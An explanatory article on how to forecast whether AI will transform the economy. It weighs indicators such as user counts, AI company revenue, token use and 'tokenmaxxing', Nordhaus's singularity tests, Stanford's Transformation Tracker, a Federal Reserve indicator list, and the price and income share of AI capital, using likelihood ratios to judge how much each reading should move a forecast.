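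In national accounts, statisticians value research that a company does for its own use mostly by what it costs. If agents cut the cost of a study from $100,000 to $18,000 and the company does no more research than before, measured investment falls, even though the company has learned just as much. The gain appears only when somebody uses the result to make something better or cheaper. AI could therefore speed up science considerably for several years before much of the effect shows up in productivity statistics.

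### Whether AI can bypass slow adoption

Forecasters who expect rapid change, including the AI Futures Project, think AI can avoid the slow reorganization that delayed the gains from electricity and computers. Automated research might quickly produce systems good enough to work as digital employees. Such a system would use the same email, spreadsheets and passwords as a remote worker. A firm could adopt it without redesigning anything, and it could learn the firm's habits as a new employee does.

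Customers of a firm that uses AI may not have to adopt it themselves. Suppose five people use AI agents to run a bookkeeping firm for 10,000 shops at a third of the usual price. The shopkeepers only change their bookkeeper, and the number of AI users rises by five at most. Anthropic says that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000, though it offers no output figures for such a company.

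Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *AI as Normal Technology* that the obstacles lie outside the AI system, so a model can't remove them by improving its own design. A digital employee still needs access to confidential records, and somebody has to answer for its mistakes. The bookkeeping firm may need a licence, and tax authorities have to accept its work. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people should deliberately keep some of these limits. They therefore expect gradual effects even if AI capabilities advance rapidly, and say a disappointing new model should not make anyone more sympathetic to their view.

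In September 2025 they also thought that AI researchers were nowhere near systems that improve themselves, though their economic argument doesn't depend on this. The claim looks too confident given the share of Anthropic's research that Claude was doing a year later, although people still direct the work.

OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex in January 2026. Codex produced about 20 percent of their tokens by early April and about 75 percent a month later. A whole department can evidently change its tools in a few months, but OpenAI pushed the change with training sessions and regular feedback. The average lawyer at a customer firm with the same product still produced only 2 percent of their tokens with Codex. Johnston and colleagues conclude that adoption depends on the organization as well as the model, since otherwise people with the same model would use it in similar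 ways.

Bontadini and colleagues describe how both sides could be right for a while. In their framework, AI helps make better AI, which keeps lowering its cost, while the firms that buy it lag behind because they first have to build organizational capital.

If the bypass view is right, the first signs should appear at AI companies, whose models would improve faster than growth in computing power can explain. Then a few firms in software and other digital services should produce far more with the same staff and take customers from larger rivals, though the number of AI users might hardly change. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead expect better models and products first, then growing backlogs wherever people must review, approve or take responsibility for the work. Output would rise later, one industry at a time. They expected the world of 2027 to look much like that of 2025.

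Both views allow for fast-moving AI companies in a slow-moving economy, so the evidence from 2026 doesn't decide between them. A better test will come when agents can do a whole job reliably and cheaply in an industry with many firms. If most of the work then moves to agents within a year or two, that would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the bottlenecks. They have said that agents reaching such thresholds would put their argument under much more acute strain, and they plan to turn their benchmark project into an early warning system.

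## Indicators for forecasting transformation

A good forecasting indicator would look different depending on whether transformation were near. To test one, a forecaster can estimate the probability of its current reading if transformation were near and divide it by the estimated probability of the same reading if it were not. The result is called a *likelihood ratio*. If the ratio is 1, the reading should not change the forecast.

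Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20 percent chance that AI will transform the economy within ten years, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If transformation were near, chatbots would almost certainly have a billion users by now, so she gives that a probability of 0.95. But a free and moderately useful chatbot would probably have reached a billion users anyway, so she puts the probability at 0.8 if transformation is not near. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies her odds by the likelihood ratio:

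*new odds = 0.25 × (0.95 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 0.30*

Odds of 0.30 equal a probability of about 23 percent, so a billion users should raise her forecast by only three percentage points. The next table compares this with a hypothetical indicator that is eight times as likely to appear if transformation is near as if it is not.

| Reading | Probability if transformation is near | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Forecast, starting from 20% |
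|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots reach a billion users | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 23% |
| Chatbots fail to reach a billion users | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 6% |
| The stronger indicator appears | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 67% |
| The stronger indicator does not appear | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 14% |

With these numbers, she would have learned much more if AI had failed to reach a billion users than she did when it succeeded. But this depends on her 0.95. Someone who expects automated systems to transform the economy without many new users would choose a lower number, and a disappointing user count would change their forecast less.

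Indicators that share a cause shouldn't count as separate evidence. A boom in data centre construction, for example, raises electricity use, spending on computers and imports of chips. Two independent indicators with likelihood ratios of 3 would take the forecast from 20 to 69 percent, but if the second follows automatically from the first, the forecast should rise only to 43 percent.

An indicator must also appear early enough to be useful for forecasting. Economic growth of 20 percent a year would be very strong evidence of transformation, but by then the transformation would already be under way.

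### Revenue and paid seats

Revenue is better evidence than a user count because customers have to pay. AI companies usually report *annualized revenue*, which projects recent sales over a year, so one unusually good month can raise it.

Accounting choices can change the revenue figure even more. On 3 September 2026, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reported that OpenAI was on track to exceed $40 billion. Later that month, news outlets widely reported $70 billion. The figure became $50 billion on 8 October, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). The $70 billion came from information given to investors so they could compare OpenAI with Anthropic.

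Anthropic and OpenAI record sales through cloud providers differently. When a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for Claude, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Accounting rules allow both methods. Switching OpenAI to Anthropic's method raised its revenue figure by 40 percent, but switching Anthropic to OpenAI's would lower its figure by only 6 to 10 percent, according to a source quoted by Axios. Readers therefore can't correct for the difference with a standard discount.

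OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Two flat months at one company are weak evidence against rapid change, since customers may have moved to Anthropic, whose annualized revenue was heading past $65 billion in September. Together, the two companies' revenue is about $115 billion, less than 0.4 percent of American GDP, and customers abroad pay part of it. Revenue of that size is at least as consistent with an ordinary productivity gain as with the beginning of a transformation.

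Some of the money also circulates among the same companies. Gil Luria, a technology analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, complained in *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) that large technology companies invest in their own suppliers and customers. Amazon, for instance, sells computing to Anthropic and owns part of it, and gains from Anthropic's rising valuation made up nearly half of Amazon's profits in one report. Luria still considered OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue real economic activity, and doubted that the technology giants accounted for an unusual share of it.

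A *paid seat* is a subscription for one person, usually bought by an employer. Seat counts exclude people who are only curious, but a company may buy 1,000 seats that only 300 people use, or get the seats in a discounted bundle with other software. Seat counts also miss programs that call a model directly and are billed by the token. If five people with agents replaced a department of fifty, the company would need fewer seats even though AI was doing far more of its work. A transformation could therefore lower seat counts, so both rises and falls are hard to interpret.

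### Tokens and business spending

Token counts include automated use that user counts miss. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October 2026, software built by outside companies was processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through Google's models, up 40 percent in three months. At that pace, traffic would almost quadruple in a year. The Gemini app's user count grew by about half over the past year, so a forecaster who followed only the app would have missed most of the growth.

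Tokens are easy to generate, however, and in early 2026 some employers rewarded staff for generating them. People called this "tokenmaxxing". A Meta employee built a leaderboard that ranked the company's roughly 85,000 workers by token use, and it recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 18 million words per worker per day. Nobody reads that much, so most of the tokens presumably came from agents processing text for other agents or rereading the same files.

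Fortune (2026) reported in April that Meta had told employees that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, and that some of them ran agents for hours to use more tokens. Amazon employees ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard, according to Roytburg, citing the Financial Times. Amazon had said the rankings wouldn't affect performance reviews, but several employees thought managers were watching them anyway. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that people distort a statistic once they are rewarded for raising it.

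Not all of the heavy use was waste. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive. This is one manager's impression of one exceptional employee, and Meta had a strong interest in showing that AI spending pays off.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that Uber had spent its entire 2026 AI budget in about four months. By mid-June, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026), Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' AI use and Amazon had dropped its leaderboard. Uber's limit was $1,500 per employee per month, and one of its senior executives had said that the productivity gains were unclear compared with the cost (Landymore, 2026, *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*). *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (ABC News, 2026) reports that an adviser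 at the consulting firm Bain said her large clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. The article also notes that tokenmaxxing had raised revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic, so revenue was distorted as well as token counts.

Token use and AI spending would therefore have risen sharply in spring 2026 whether or not AI was making anyone more productive, so the rise is very weak evidence of productivity gains, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Growth since the summer is better evidence, because companies now have a reason to ask what they are getting for the money. Google's 40 percent increase came mostly after the caps.

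Business spending on AI is more informative when compared with wages. According to Ramp data cited by Landymore, the businesses most committed to AI spend about $7,500 per employee per month, or $90,000 a year. The median American firm in the survey described by RIETI planned to spend about $300 per employee in 2026. If ordinary firms began spending even a tenth of their payroll on AI and kept doing so under a budget, that would be hard to explain without large gains. A few technology companies spending as much on AI as they pay their engineers is much weaker evidence, since several of them sell AI.

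### Nordhaus's tests

In a 2021 paper, the economist William Nordhaus asked whether the world was approaching an *economic singularity*, a point after which advances in computing and AI would make growth accelerate rapidly. He proposed six tests and concluded that the singularity was not near.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* lists his tests and says which ones it uses.

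| Nordhaus's test | Why it matters | Used by the Stanford lab? |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | Growth no longer has to wait for workers | No, because timely estimates are hard to make |
| Productivity growth is rising | Each hour of work and each machine produces more | Yes |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Machines do more of the work, so their owners receive more of the income | Yes |
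| Capital is growing faster than output, at an increasing rate | Machines are piling up because they are useful without workers | No, because the direction is ambiguous |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Computers and software are the machines that would take over | Yes |
| More productivity growth is missing from official accounts | Standard statistics overlook new digital benefits | No, because nobody publishes regular estimates |

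Data centres show why the fourth test is ambiguous. Companies build them before the centres produce much, so capital first grows faster than output. If AI later made each data centre far more productive, output would start growing faster than capital. A rising ratio of capital to output could mean that transformation is coming, or that companies have built too much.

Capital's ability to replace labour is the most important of the six indicators because it determines whether weak links hold back growth. Without a direct measure of it, the other five can only show its effects.

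### Stanford's twelve indicators

The lab added other series to the three tests it kept, making 12 American indicators in all. It named the collection the Transformation Tracker, after first calling it the Takeoff Tracker. At the launch in June 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson warned against relying on "anecdotes or lagging indicators" (Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026)), but the tracker consists largely of lagging indicators. The lab chose direct measures of economic impact over earlier, more speculative signs, and it publishes data on jobs and adoption separately.

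| Group | Indicator | Grade on 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Output | Neutral |
| | Labour productivity | Neutral |
| | Total factor productivity | Neutral |
| Capital's income | Share of all income | Strong |
| | Share of spending on electronics, through the whole supply chain | Neutral |
| | Highest such share in any industry | Neutral |
| Information capital | Computing and similar equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild |
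| | Software as a share of software and research assets | Mild |
| | Software and research as a share of business assets | Strong |
| Energy | Growth in energy consumption | Neutral |
| | Growth in electricity generation | Mild |
| Finance | Ten-year interest rate after inflation | Mild |

The supply-chain measures are meant to show whether machines could make more machines without people. Suppose a company sells a server for $100. It pays $10 in wages, keeps $20 for its owners and spends $70 on chips. The chipmaker pays $30 in wages and keeps $40. Capital's share is then $60 of the $100, or 60 percent. At 100 percent, nobody along the chain would earn wages, and production could expand as fast as the machines could copy themselves. The American figures for capital's share are flat or falling slightly, which is some of the clearest evidence that this shift has not started.

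Interest rates could give an earlier warning. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest. Companies would also pay more to borrow if new machines earned higher returns. But government borrowing and construction booms also raise interest rates, so a moderate rise could have an ordinary cause.

The lab grades each indicator by comparing it with its own past. It fits a straight-line trend to data from about 1997 to 2019, then simulates how the series would have behaved if it had stopped trending in 2010 and only fluctuated as usual. If the latest one-year average is higher than 95 percent of the simulations, the indicator counts as strong evidence of transformation. Between 80 and 95 percent is mild evidence, 20 to 80 percent is neutral, and below 20 percent is contradictory.

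With this method, the lab deliberately gives credit to any series that kept climbing after 2010, because it regards a lasting trend as evidence. But both indicators with a strong grade, capital's share of income and the share of business assets made up of software and research, began rising long before chatbots and would probably have kept rising without generative AI. Since similar readings would be likely even if transformation were not near, they should hardly change a forecast, whatever their grade.

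Some of the grades could also be due to chance. If every series had only fluctuated around its 2010 level, each would still have a one in five chance of reaching at least a mild grade, so two or three of the 12 would be expected to reach one. Six have, which is more than chance would usually produce, but several of those six were driven by the same spending on computers and software.

In May the Stanford Digital Economy Lab graded seven indicators as neutral, three as mild and two as strong, according to its research note. By July one more indicator had moved from neutral to mild. An earlier version of the tracker, then called the Takeoff Tracker, graded interest rates as neutral, so they account for the change. Overall, the lab finds no decisive evidence of transformation. Output and productivity growth, the indicators closest to the definition of transformative AI, are all neutral.

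### The Federal Reserve list

Soto and colleagues published a list of public indicators in July 2026, arranged in the order economists expect a general purpose technology to have its effects. Models first become more capable and cheaper. Firms then invest in and adopt them, and productivity and employment change only after that.

For capabilities, the list uses METR's estimates of how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model completes half the time. In mid-2026 that length was doubling every several months. Finishing a task in a test doesn't mean a company can do the same work at a reasonable cost, so the list also includes the cost of AI chips. It adds the prices of South Korea's chip exports, because two Korean companies make about 70 percent of the world's main type of memory chip. Soto and colleagues left out the prices firms pay for AI. Large customers often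 negotiate their own rates, and a better model may cost more per token but need fewer tokens.

The investment indicators include capital spending by the largest technology companies. By May, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta planned to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026, up from just under $400 billion the year before, according to Roytburg. These totals include spending unrelated to AI, such as warehouses, and omit some leased data centres. Construction spending on data centres is an earlier indicator, because companies construct the buildings before they install the servers. If companies kept raising their budgets while construction levelled off, the likely reasons would be shortages or a shift from building to software. Survey rates of adoption by firms also belong to the investment stage.

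The final group of indicators includes productivity in industries with more and less exposure to AI, unemployment and participation among young people, and layoffs and job openings in the information industry. Soto and colleagues say three developments might signal a broader change: a lasting shift in employment among exposed groups, a link between capital spending and productivity gains, or a widening productivity gap between exposed and unexposed industries. They concluded in July that the evidence fitted a building phase.

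The indicators on this list that change earliest provide weaker evidence about economic transformation. Capability test results change years before productivity does, but they cannot settle whether the economy will change as quickly as the models do, as the AI Futures Project expects and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt. An increase in the length of tasks that models can complete in METR's tests is almost equally likely on either view. A widening productivity gap between industries would distinguish between the two views much better, but it would probably appear years later. Indicators in the middle of the list, such as ordinary firms' spending on AI, help forecasters most because they change before productivity does and still depend on whether AI is useful to those firms.

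In her 2025 opinion piece *Measuring AI's economic impact*, the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle calls GDP a lagging indicator at best. She suggests tracking energy and data use, AI agents, how people spend their time, and changes in how firms and industries organize themselves, which official agencies mostly don't measure. Time-use surveys would be especially helpful for AI. If accountants spent half as long on tax returns, a diary of their working day would show it even if their firm's revenue stayed the same.

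### The price and income share of AI capital

Bontadini and colleagues propose two indicators that work best together. They treat the software, data and computing power behind AI as one kind of capital. The first indicator is the share of income that goes to the owners of this capital. The second is its *rental price*, which is what a firm pays to use one unit of AI of constant quality for a given period.

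A formula links the two:

*ln(AI capital's income ÷ labour's income) = constant + (σ − 1) × ln(wage ÷ rental price of AI)*

Here σ is again the elasticity of substitution, this time between AI and labour, and ln is the natural logarithm. When AI gets cheaper, firms use more of it. AI's share of income rises if σ is above 1, because the extra use outweighs the lower price, and falls if σ is below 1.

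Suppose AI capital earns $2 for every $60 of wages, and the price of AI relative to labour halves. If the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 1.5, AI's income rises to about $2.80 for every $60 of wages. If σ is 0.5, it falls to about $1.40, even though firms use more AI. So if AI's share of income rises while its relative price falls, that suggests AI is replacing labour easily. The Stanford lab found this ease of substitution too difficult to measure directly.

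They estimate the price from 21 model releases between March 2023 and March 2026. A million tokens from the leading models cost $45 when GPT-4 came out and about $21 three years later. The fitted trend falls 24.5 percent a year. Adjusted for the models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index, the fall is 38.5 percent a year, with a confidence interval from 14 to 56 percent. Jonathan Haskel, one of the four economists, gives a rounder figure of 30 percent in a summary on his blog (Haskel (2026)).

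The adjustment for quality is rough because it simply divides the price by the capability score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150, so GPT-5 counts as only 15 percent more useful. That is probably much too little for anyone who needs a task done that the older model couldn't do. The trend also leaves out DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that cost $1.37 per million tokens. The real fall is therefore probably faster than 38.5 percent.

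Owners of AI equipment set the rent to cover their costs:

*rental price = purchase price × (required return + wear + expected yearly fall in price)*

A $10,000 server has to rent for $5,500 a year if its owner wants a 5 percent return, it loses 20 percent of its usefulness a year, and new servers get 30 percent cheaper each year. The spring 2026 draft of the paper has a minus sign before the last term, the price decline. That looks like a mistake, because it would make the rent here negative and the draft's definitions imply a plus sign. The sign doesn't affect the measured price trend.

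Cloud services distort the income share. Suppose a consulting firm earns $10 million, pays $7 million in wages and spends $1 million on AI subscriptions. National accounts treat the subscriptions as something the firm used up, like electricity, so the firm appears to have no AI capital and the $1 million counts as the AI company's revenue. If the firm had owned the same AI, its AI capital would have earned $1 million, or a seventh of its wage bill.

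Failing to count rented cloud hardware and model access as investment makes AI look less important in the firms that use it and more important in the firms that sell it. For the whole economy, the two errors roughly cancel unless AI companies make unusually high profits. New international accounting standards partly fix this by counting some long-term leases of cloud hardware as investment, but they leave out pay-as-you-go access to models, the most common arrangement.

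In American data up to 2024, the share of income going to software and related capital has risen sharply since 2017, mostly within the software industry, with only a modest rise in other industries. Adding cloud payments back makes the rise in other industries noticeably larger, though these payments include ordinary cloud storage as well as AI.

Bontadini and colleagues also estimated how readily firms substituted between inputs in nine industries in 12 countries before 2020. The elasticity of substitution was 0.54 between capital and labour and 0.39 between software and everything else. If AI behaves like earlier software, its falling price should reduce its share of income. AI companies' revenue has still grown, but this doesn't prove that σ is above 1, because the formula describes firms that have finished adjusting to a new price. Many firms are buying AI for the first time, and better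 models keep adding uses. The evidence would be much stronger if AI's share of income kept rising in many industries after most firms had adopted it.

### What economists' growth forecasts imply

In a companion paper, *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) argue that AI is already noticeably affecting official American productivity figures. They expect AI to add up to one percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI is everywhere but in the productivity statistics…* (2025). The forecast assumes that recent trends in investment and productivity continue.

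One estimate used as evidence that AI has already had an effect covers much more than AI. By that estimate, software, including research on software, contributed half of American labour productivity growth from 2017 to 2024. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, and accounting programs and online shops count as software too.

Company executives surveyed in summer 2026 expected less, about 0.6 points a year over the next three years. They were predicting results for their own firms, while the economists were predicting a long-run national average, so neither figure can be used to confirm the other.

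Even the higher forecast is for ordinary gains. Adding one percentage point to the 1.5 percent productivity growth of the 2010s would give 2.5 percent a year, a little below the pace of the computer boom. If productivity grew that fast for several years, a forecaster should become more confident in the economists' estimate but not much more confident in transformation, because productivity would probably grow that fast without it too.

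Financial markets also provide forecasts. Coyle noted in 2025 that AI and technology companies accounted for about three quarters of that year's gains in the S&P 500. But share prices reflect expected profits, and a company can become very profitable by taking customers from its rivals. Long-term interest rates depend on growth in the whole economy, so they are the better market indicator of transformation.

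### Readings that should change a forecast

The thresholds in the last column are rough judgements. Each is a reading that would be much less likely if AI were bringing only ordinary gains.

| Indicator | What it measures | Lead or lag | Main flaw | Reading in 2026 | Reading that should change a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User counts | People or accounts that used a product | Leads by years | Would be high in either case | ChatGPT: about 1.2 billion a week; Gemini app: over 1 billion a month | Further growth should change it very little; a lasting fall should lower it |
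| Work hours assisted by AI | How much workers use it | Leads | Relies on workers' estimates and misses agents working alone | 6.3% of American work hours in spring | Over 20%, with more time saved per hour of use |
| AI companies' revenue | What customers pay | Leads slightly | Accounting methods differ | OpenAI: about $50 billion a year; Anthropic: heading past $65 billion in September | Tenfold growth, mostly from customers outside technology |
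| Business spending on AI | What employers give up for it | Leads slightly | Some firms rewarded use for its own sake | About $300 per employee a year at a typical American firm; $7,500 a month among the heaviest spenders | A tenth of payroll at ordinary firms with budget limits |
| Tokens processed | Text that models read and write | Leads | Easy to produce without any benefit | Google's outside traffic up 40% in three months | None alone; rapid growth matters if ordinary firms' spending rises too |
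| Length of tasks that AI can finish | Technical ability | Leads by years | Mostly software tasks, at 50% success | Doubling every several months | Whole jobs in many occupations, done reliably for less than a worker's pay |
| AI's share of AI research | Whether AI speeds up its own progress | Leads by years | Companies grade themselves | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August | Most of the work, with progress faster than growth in computing explains |
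| Price and income share of AI capital | How easily AI replaces labour | Price leads, share lags | Cloud payments hide AI in the firms that use it | Price falling by about 38% a year; share rising slowly outside software up to 2024 | Share rising steeply in many industries while the price keeps falling |
| Interest rates after inflation | Expected growth in the whole economy | Leads | Government borrowing and construction also raise them | Mild evidence on the Stanford tracker | A rise of several points that borrowing can't explain |
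| Productivity gap between more and less exposed industries | Whether gains appear where people use AI most | Lags | Exposed industries were already growing faster | Steady | A gap that widens for two years or more |
| National productivity growth | Output per hour in the whole economy | Lags | Revisions and recoveries can hide or imitate an effect | 2.4% in the year to the third quarter | Over 4% a year for three years |
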